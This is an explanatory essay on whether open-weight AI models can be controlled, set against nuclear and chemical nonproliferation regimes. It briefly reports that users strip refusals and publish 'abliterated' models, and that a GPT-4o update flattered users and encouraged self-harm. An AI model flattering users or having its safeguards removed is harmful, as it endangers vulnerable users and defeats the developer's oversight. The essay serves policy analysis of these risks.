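# The spread of open and cheap AI models, and why it is harder to control than nuclear or chemical weapons

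## What open-weight models are and why they are compared with weapons of mass destruction

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. Companies in several countries publish such models, and the best now trail the most capable private systems by months. The same model that drafts a legal brief may also help someone plan an attack, so governments and researchers ask whether anyone can limit its spread. Many of them look to the history of nuclear and chemical weapons, which states have kept in fairly few hands, largely by inspecting facilities and accounting for materials. These methods are harder to apply to a published AI model because it is a computer file, and copying it uses up no material that an inspector could count.

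### Weights, training and running a model

A language model is a very large calculation. It turns a piece of text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers stored in the model, and produces a probability for each word fragment that might come next. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The stored numbers, called weights, start out random. During training, the developer feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicted each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to guide, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

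All that spending produces a file. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has roughly 120 billion weights, which at one byte each would take up about 120 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them, so each answer costs a tiny fraction of what training did. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further to change its behavior, is also cheap compared with the original training.

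Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes technical skill and a lot of computing power. They expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk of deliberate misuse of these models. However, people who download a model can rent the chips to run it instead of owning them.

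The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls. Users send requests to a service and get answers back, as with OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, are open-weight. Bengio and colleagues set out seven steps between full secrecy and full openness. Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. At the most open end, a developer publishes the weights, training data and code, and places no restrictions on their use.

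Most downloadable models are released without their training data and code, and Llama's licence restricts what users may do, though people often call all such models "open source". These limits matter much less to the spread of models than to a scientist who wants to reproduce the training, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

### What a developer gives up on publication

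A company that hosts its own model can monitor and filter requests, close the account of a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents, and patch or replace the model for everyone at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, notes that once someone downloads a model, the developer loses each of these powers over that copy. The new holder can, without the developer's help or knowledge, remove safety mechanisms, compress the model for cheaper hardware, connect it to other software so that it acts on its own, and pass the result on.

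According to Tse and colleagues, a developer that has released a model's weights cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse back to its source. It also cannot ban users, because there are no accounts to close. Shipping filters with the model does not help much either. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user can trivially switch off any safety tool outside the model, because it is just another program on the user's own machine. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove than these external tools.

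If a released model has a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who built products on the old one have to choose to install it, and someone who wants the flaw will keep using the old version.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that open-weight models are harder to withdraw than closed ones. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b this way, because it is an open-weight model, and users were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

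A developer can therefore open a closed model later, but cannot reverse an open release. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious thresholds for release than developers of closed ones. Their conclusion has some credibility because the framework comes jointly from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, rather than from a competitor selling a closed model.

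Closed models, whose weights are kept private, can also be misused. Users find ways around their safeguards, and a thief could use stolen weights much as anyone can use the downloaded weights of an open model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

The losses are also hard to separate from the reasons people want these models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats an earlier list of five properties that set downloadable models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, and the developer's inability to rescind access or monitor use. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building relies on outsiders being unable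 to monitor its use, as does a person with something to hide.

### A weapon, or help toward one

People compare AI models with weapons of mass destruction in two ways, and often switch between them. The first comparison likens the model itself to a weapon. In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat running for UN secretary-general, called for regulating AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. She warned that in a third world war the threat would come from AI as well as from nuclear arms (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). The second comparison treats a model as something that could help a person obtain a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or carry out a damaging cyberattack. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the standard example of a system that helps scientists synthesise new drug compounds but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

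Most of the argument about open models relies on the second comparison. One reason is that publishing a model's weights clearly changes the risk of misuse, while its effect on other dangers is much less clear. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, out of their framework for open-weight models because they find no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards commonly include filters and monitoring, which a developer loses when it publishes the weights.

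What there is to control also depends on which sense is meant. If the model were itself the weapon, each copy of its file would be another warhead. If the model is a source of help, it is closer to a knowledgeable adviser, and a would-be poisoner still has to obtain ingredients, equipment and some practical skill. How much the help matters then depends on how much a lack of knowledge was holding the poisoner back. Cyberattacks fit this picture least well, since a capable model can both work out the attack and write the software that carries it out.

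*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, accepts that AI might help people acquire weapons of mass destruction but plays down the risk. It argues that having more physics PhDs would also make it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. The commentary is right that helping someone build a weapon is different from being a weapon, but it seems to understate the danger. A doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, who may well refuse to take part, while a model with its refusals removed can be copied to a thousand places within a week.

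### Where the nuclear comparison came from

The best-known version of the nuclear comparison is the call for an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far beyond human ability. This agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and could track developers by their use of chips and electricity. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed the idea within weeks, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023).

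Altman raised the idea again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reports. In November 2026, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with international oversight, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's original proposal had little to do with published models. It covered a small number of very large projects, which an inspector could find by their electricity use, and OpenAI expressly wanted open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" left free of licences and audits. An agency that monitored developers in this way would have much less control over a model that somebody had already built and posted online, which is the harder problem once published models become capable enough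 to worry about.

### What scholars have made of it

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. Works had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing treaties to cover AI-enabled weapons. Because these criteria favour authors who already found nuclear history useful, the review is more reliable on how scholars use the analogy than on how many reject it.

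In the works Hatz cites, critics of the nuclear comparison repeatedly name the same differences. AI is software, while bombs and reactors are physical objects. It changes faster than institutions can respond. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. Outsiders struggle to verify what a developer is doing, and no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz also notes that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI chips somewhat as governments control uranium, concede that releasing a model's trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

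The main objection to the comparison is that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy, while nuclear technology is not. According to AI Frontiers, nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and the most consequential use of splitting the atom has been the bomb, whereas the most common uses of AI are likely to be commercial. On this view, rules designed for weapons would mostly affect people using AI for ordinary work.

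Klyman and Piliero apply the objection to the practical problem of where to draw a line. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, two processes that Klyman and Piliero say have no peaceful purpose. Inspectors can therefore look for either process, but no setting or separate ability distinguishes a harmful AI system from a harmless one.

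AI Frontiers adds that even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually with performance. The argument holds for rivalry between states, where being a year behind may matter a lot. It is less reassuring about an attacker who needs only a certain level of help, because a model that can provide that help will still be able to do so after better models are released.

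Hatz replies that people can learn from the analogy even where it fails as a template. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have had countries hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and one study Hatz reviews warns that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime bomb programme, and another author concludes that AI developers should not count on keeping their key ideas secret. Hatz counts even the finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI as a lesson, and it has already led several authors to favour controlling chips over inspecting software.

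This is a sound defence of studying nuclear history, but it leaves much of the critics' case intact, because they mostly objected to copying nuclear institutions, which Hatz does not propose. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology also weakens the claim that AI is a weapon far more than the claim that it can help someone make one. A technology can be overwhelmingly peaceful and still have a few abilities that governments don't want to be widely available. People disagree about whether governments can do anything about those abilities once the weights are public.

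Some people think nobody can control a capable model after it is published. Others think governments and developers can still limit the spread of the most dangerous models, mainly by acting before release and by controlling chips. Defenders of open release argue that it adds little to the danger that existing models, the internet and other tools already pose. Others expect dangerous abilities to spread and want society to build its defences before they do.

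## How nuclear and chemical weapons are controlled

Governments have kept nuclear weapons scarce mainly by controlling the enriched uranium and plutonium needed to make them. This approach works less well for chemical weapons, because ordinary industry uses many of the same ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans toxic chemicals when they are intended for use as weapons, and inspectors check the factories most likely to be used to make them. Both systems have had serious failures, but few states hold either kind of weapon.

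### Why a bomb needs a large plant

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the only one of the two that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and around 90% for most weapons. The two forms are chemically almost identical and differ by only about 1% in mass, so each machine separates them only slightly and an enrichment plant needs thousands of machines.

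Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A separate plant then has to extract the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The used fuel is so radioactive that workers handle it by remote control from behind thick shielding.

Installations like these are hard to hide. A reactor gives off heat that satellites can pick up, and reprocessing releases gases that instruments can detect from a distance. Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, are the hardest to spot because they use fairly little power and can fit underground. Iran began building two, at Natanz and near Qom, without telling the IAEA. An exiled opposition group exposed the Natanz plant in 2002 and Western governments exposed the one near Qom in 2009, both before enrichment had started there. Klyman and Piliero add that large movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and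 scientists across borders are relatively easy to notice.

Civilian and military nuclear work are harder to separate than Klyman and Piliero suggest. France reprocesses fuel from its power stations, and a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can make weapons material if its operators keep enriching it. Someone therefore has to check what these plants produce and where it goes.

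### How inspectors account for the material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. One study that Hatz reviews argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

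Inspectors need to know how much missing nuclear material would matter. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which the possibility of someone making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below that level of enrichment.

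A plant's operator measures the nuclear material present at the start of a period, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves, and compares the result with a physical inventory at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors check the records against their own measurements and look for signs of cheating. The glossary's examples include falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another site during an inspection. A state might also remove a little material at a time until it has a significant quantity.

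Whole fuel assemblies are easy to count, but operators have to measure liquids and powders, and measurements have errors. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. So inspectors also rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

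How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take about a week for material that is almost ready and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. A report on Iran by the IAEA (2025) gives one month as the goal for detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA's limited budget is part of the reason these thresholds are not lower. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as already chronically underfunded.

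Accounting also misses material that inspectors don't know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA reports that 137 states had both the protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but could reach that conclusion only for declared material in another 61. According to the glossary, absolute assurance is impossible, and safeguards aim to provide credible assurance and to deter cheating through the risk of early detection.

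Exporting countries also restrict what they sell. The Zangger Committee, a group of NPT members that began meeting in 1971, keeps a "trigger list" of materials and specialised equipment. A member that exports anything on the list to a state the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state must require IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar list and a second one for dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also contribute in a major way to building a bomb. Its lists cover software and technical know-how as well as hardware. The IAEA belongs to neither group, and each government must enforce the rules on its own companies.

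### Where the nuclear controls failed

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts nine states that now have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and IAEA safeguards there cover only particular facilities and materials. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. North Korea joined the treaty but still produced plutonium, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa secretly built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

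The worst failure of export controls involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and supplier names back to Pakistan, where he went on to lead the enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, spreading the orders among middlemen and workshops in several countries. Libya also received documents describing a weapon design. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

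Khan's network may be the nearest nuclear parallel to a leaked AI model, because much of what it sold was information that a buyer could copy. But while a downloaded AI model is complete, Khan's customers still had to obtain thousands of precisely made machines and keep them running. Libya never managed to do this, and a shipment of parts gave the clearest proof that it was trying.

Iran shows how much inspectors depend on access. The IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and said it could not tell whether the related nuclear material was still outside its safeguards. In June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that morning Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed facilities, and by November 2026 the IAEA still did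 not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Despite these failures, the record is much better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Inspections and export controls are only part of the reason, since cost and American security guarantees also discouraged states from trying to build them.

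AI could make the IAEA's work harder. Allison and Herzog modelled the contest between technologies that help states acquire nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others catch them. In their scenarios, AI speeds up progress in the technologies for acquiring weapons while detection improves in steps, which leaves more uncertainty about whether anyone would notice a secret programme. The result depends heavily on the assumed rates of progress. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes an AI system that two American laboratories are developing to help inspectors spot anomalies in data from reprocessing plants.

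### The Nth Country Experiment

The scarcity of nuclear material has limited the spread of nuclear weapons more than secrecy has. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. One author whom Hatz reviews finds that Szilárd's success was limited or ambiguous at best.

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, tested how well the remaining secrets kept others from designing a bomb. It asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design one using only public sources. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get nuclear weapons. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

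The physicists had a library and access to computers, but no classified information. To test an idea, they described an experiment in writing, and the laboratory's experts sent back an estimate of the result. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb the United States used in 1945, partly because the easier one didn't seem challenging enough. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Dobson and Selden later said they had learned that it would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

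Nobody in the experiment built the device, and the physicists relied on experts' answers instead of real tests, which would have been expensive and slow. They also didn't have to obtain plutonium, which takes a state years and a reactor. Still, it seems fair to conclude that three capable people could get past most of the secrecy around bomb design more than half a century ago, and that controls on material have since done more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

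An AI model that explained bomb design clearly would therefore threaten nuclear controls less than one that helped someone produce fissile material or hide a plant that makes it.

### A ban on a purpose

Chemical weapons have no ingredient as scarce as plutonium. Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, and industry uses all three in large amounts today. Much of the relevant chemistry was published decades ago. Banning every dangerous substance would shut down a good part of the chemical industry.

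The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gets around this by defining weapons by intent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose the treaty allows, and in a type and amount that fit that purpose. The same test applies to precursors, the chemicals used to make toxic ones. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in a bomb. The rule also covers chemicals that the treaty doesn't list. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, that family of chemicals was not yet listed, but using it as a weapon was already illegal.

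A ban based on intent is difficult to inspect, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that inspectors use to decide where to look. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says the chemicals were selected on the basis of toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial usefulness. According to the treaty's *Annex on Chemicals*, one ground for putting a chemical in Schedule 1 is its past development or use as a weapon. The schedule includes sarin and ricin, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3, which includes phosgene, covers chemicals that industry may make in such quantities. The OPCW's published text of the annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

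Member states declare their activities involving these chemicals, and inspectors visit plants to check that the declarations are accurate and complete. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these routine visits as cooperative, with no investigative element. The convention also covers some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Members may not send Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals to states outside the convention, and may send them Schedule 3 chemicals only if the recipient certifies how it will use them and pledges not to pass them on.

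A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere on the other's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. No state used this power in the convention's first 25 years, although it appears far stronger than any the IAEA has.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also required countries to destroy the chemical weapons they already had. The United States declared nearly 30,000 metric tons and Russia about 40,000, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States originally had ten years to finish but needed more than one extension. It destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304 metric tons in all. The OPCW had 193 member states, and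 only four countries remained outside the convention.

### Why chemical weapons are the closer comparison

AI models are more like chemicals than plutonium. Most holders want them for ordinary reasons, the knowledge is widely available, and a danger may lie in how someone uses an otherwise legal product. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can agree to ban chemical weapons in these circumstances without banning the chemical industry.

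Controls on chemical weapons are easier to enforce than controls on AI models, partly because inspectors can look for suspicious quantities. An inspector can ask why a paint factory has fifty times as much of a precursor as it could use. But a hospital and a poisoner could run identical copies of the same model, and neither would need an unusual number of copies. Chemical weapons also take up space, corrode their containers and run out, so an attacker who wants more has to make more.

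The nuclear and chemical regimes mainly bind states, so small groups are a weak point in both. The chemical convention requires members to write its prohibitions into their criminal law, and the OPCW acknowledges that people could make chemical weapons in small laboratories or even at home. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that this duty extends to the risks from AI. They note that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor models that such groups might use. An attacker's later purchases and experiments may attract attention even when nobody can see what the attacker asks a model.

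The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a private group can make a chemical weapon but struggle to produce it in bulk or use it well. In the early 1990s the cult recruited trained chemists, bought supplies through front companies and spent millions of dollars on a plant meant to produce sarin by the tonne. The plant never worked as intended. The cult made smaller amounts and used them to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks injured thousands more. The subway death toll would probably have been far higher if the sarin had been purer and the cult had spread it more effectively, which suggests that the cult needed more than knowledge of the chemistry.

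The convention had not yet taken effect, but routine inspections of declared plants would probably not have found the cult's plant. The police came closer to finding it. Neighbours had complained of fumes from the cult's compound, and by late 1994 police had found traces of sarin by-products in soil nearby, but they did not raid the site until two days after the subway attack.

Syria's deception was on a larger scale, and it took place while Syria was a member of the convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but from 2014 on, the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was complete. OPCW investigators later blamed Syrian government forces for further sarin and chlorine attacks, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights.

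Proof of a hidden stock came only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found undeclared munitions in May 2026, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The new government had helped with 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. France told the Security Council that the find had only begun to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs by Syria, the first such destruction since 2014.

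The 2023 milestone covered only the chemical weapons that states had declared, and Syria had hidden some of its own. Inspectors could still find and count those weapons more than a decade later, and destroying them left fewer in the world.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Published model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce input** | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Few; many ingredients are industrial goods | Advanced chips, needed in large numbers for training but far fewer for running a finished model |
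| **Visibility** | High for reactors and reprocessing; lower for centrifuge plants | Moderate for large plants; low for small laboratories | Large training sites are visible; a copy on a private computer is not |
| **Cost of copying** | Very high; each weapon needs more material | Moderate; each batch needs more chemicals | Close to zero |
| **Number of holders** | Nine states | Eight states declared stockpiles and destroyed them; Syria is destroying a hidden remainder; other secret holders are unknown | Unknown; users download popular models millions of times a month |
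| **Civilian use** | Power, medicine and research use related materials and plants | Very wide for many ingredients; little for the deadliest agents | Very wide, with the same file serving peaceful and harmful uses |
| **Possibility of recall** | Yes; South Africa dismantled its bombs | Yes, though destruction took decades and states can hide stocks | None for copies that people have already downloaded |

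## The view that published models cannot be controlled

People who hold this view think publishing a model ends any real chance of controlling it, because no inspector can find out who has a copy or what they use it for. Some go further and say the cost of building an equally capable model falls so fast that keeping any one model private only postpones the spread of its abilities. This second claim could be true even if nobody ever published a model, because it depends on falling costs rather than copying.

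### Why copies escape control

A 120-gigabyte file, roughly the size of a large open-weight model, takes about 16 minutes to download over a gigabit connection, and whoever shares it keeps a copy. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only if its members have something that others can get only from them. Anyone who has downloaded a model can pass it on, so a cartel in AI models would have to include every user.

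Taking a model off a website does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4chan, which its maker fine-tuned on racist hate speech. People downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before it was taken down from Hugging Face. The removal probably kept it from a much bigger audience. There is far less time to act when a model is popular. People download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 3 million times a month, so each day's delay in removing it would allow about 100,000 more downloads.

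Developers also can no longer see how people use a model once it has been downloaded, and Tse and colleagues consider several responses. Developers could build in a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the model's output, or a fingerprint that identifies a modified model as a descendant of the original. Both are harder to maintain once users have the weights. Developers can also study misuse of similar closed models, monitor the modified versions that people post publicly, and share warnings about incidents. These methods may show which kinds of misuse are common, but not what a particular group is doing with its private copy.

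This part of the argument is somewhat overstated for the largest models, because a cloud company that rents out the hardware has its customers' payment details even if it doesn't know what they are running.

National borders offer little protection. A government can forbid its own companies to publish or use a model, and most hospitals and banks would comply, but someone planning an attack could download the same model from abroad. Nuclear export controls are also weaker when a supplier ignores them, but centrifuge parts have to be physically transported, which allowed Western governments to intercept a shipment to Libya in 2003.

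A dangerous ability stays private only if every developer that could publish it holds back. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with the same ability, and each independently has a 90% chance of deciding not to. The chance that all ten hold back is about 35%, and with twenty developers it is about 12%. Real decisions aren't independent, because one law may bind several companies and one release may encourage others. Still, the more developers there are with the ability, the less likely they are to all hold back.

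One skilled person can also remove a model's safeguards for everybody else. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already offers thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced models, from which someone has deliberately removed the guardrails. People who want such a model don't need to know how to fine-tune one. Sarin, by contrast, can't be downloaded, so Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit its own chemists and build its own plant to make it.

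### The frontier and a fixed capability

Even if every developer kept its weights private, dangerous abilities might still spread as they became cheaper to reproduce. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) by distinguishing two things a policy might try to control.

Frontier models are the best models at any given time. Training one keeps getting more expensive and may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so only a few organisations can do it. Toner thinks export controls on chips could realistically reduce the number of organisations that can.

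The other is a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive, but later developers can match it for much less. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Keeping a fixed capability scarce would eventually require stopping people from putting eight processors in a basement, and Toner considers export controls useless for that.

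A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, so the required level of capability is fixed. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the first model with some dangerous ability takes twice that. If better methods halve the requirement every year, then after two years developers can match the ability with half the legal threshold, and the law no longer covers them. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more developers, most of them harmless.

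Toner considers the objection that the frontier matters because defenders with the best models could stop attackers who have older ones. She thinks this may partly work in some cases, but she doesn't regard it as a reason to aim for nonproliferation. Still, a fixed capability may become less dangerous as defenses improve. If a power company repairs its software, the hacking skill that would have been enough to break into its network last year may not be enough this year. Vaccines can offer similar protection against a virus, but developing them and giving them to everyone takes much longer.

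### A bomb that needs less uranium every year

Toner compares the problem to an imaginary world in which a small nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, and the uranium can be less and less enriched. At first, inspectors could focus on large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

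Toner gives no figures, but a rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. If the amount needed for a bomb started at the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and halved every year, it would be about 200 grams after seven years. The top metre of a hectare of typical soil contains roughly 40 kilograms of uranium, including about 300 grams of uranium-235. Extracting it would still take a lot of work, but the required enrichment is also falling in this scenario, so inspectors who began with a few enrichment plants would have to consider farmland as well.

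Inspectors would also miss more, even though they would have to visit more places more often. In the earlier example of a reprocessing plant, measurements were uncertain by 80 kilograms of plutonium, or ten significant quantities. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also halved every year, the same uncertainty would amount to 1,280 significant quantities after seven years.

A government trying to keep a fixed AI capability scarce could start by licensing a few large data centres. Some years later it would have to check what people were running on office servers, and then on laptops. Toner expects a serious attempt to be ineffective and damaging to freedom. Kembery discusses an extreme case in which a government would have to regulate almost every device with the power of a smartphone, and calls that impossible.

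The thought experiment depends on the requirement falling to something ordinary people own. If a dangerous ability always needed at least a small data centre, governments would have many places to check, but checking them might be feasible. Nobody has shown where that minimum lies. But the imaginary world is easier to control than the real one in another respect, because everyone who wants a bomb has to make one. With AI, a single developer can reach the capability and publish it for everyone else.

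### Five routes of proliferation

Kembery set out an early version of this view in a July 2024 Cambridge master's dissertation. Many plans for governing AI then relied on what Kembery calls "Big Compute". Powerful models needed huge, expensive data centres, so regulators could find the few companies involved and use the amount of computation in training as a rough guide to danger. Kembery described five developments that might undermine these plans and called them SHADOW, for small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight.

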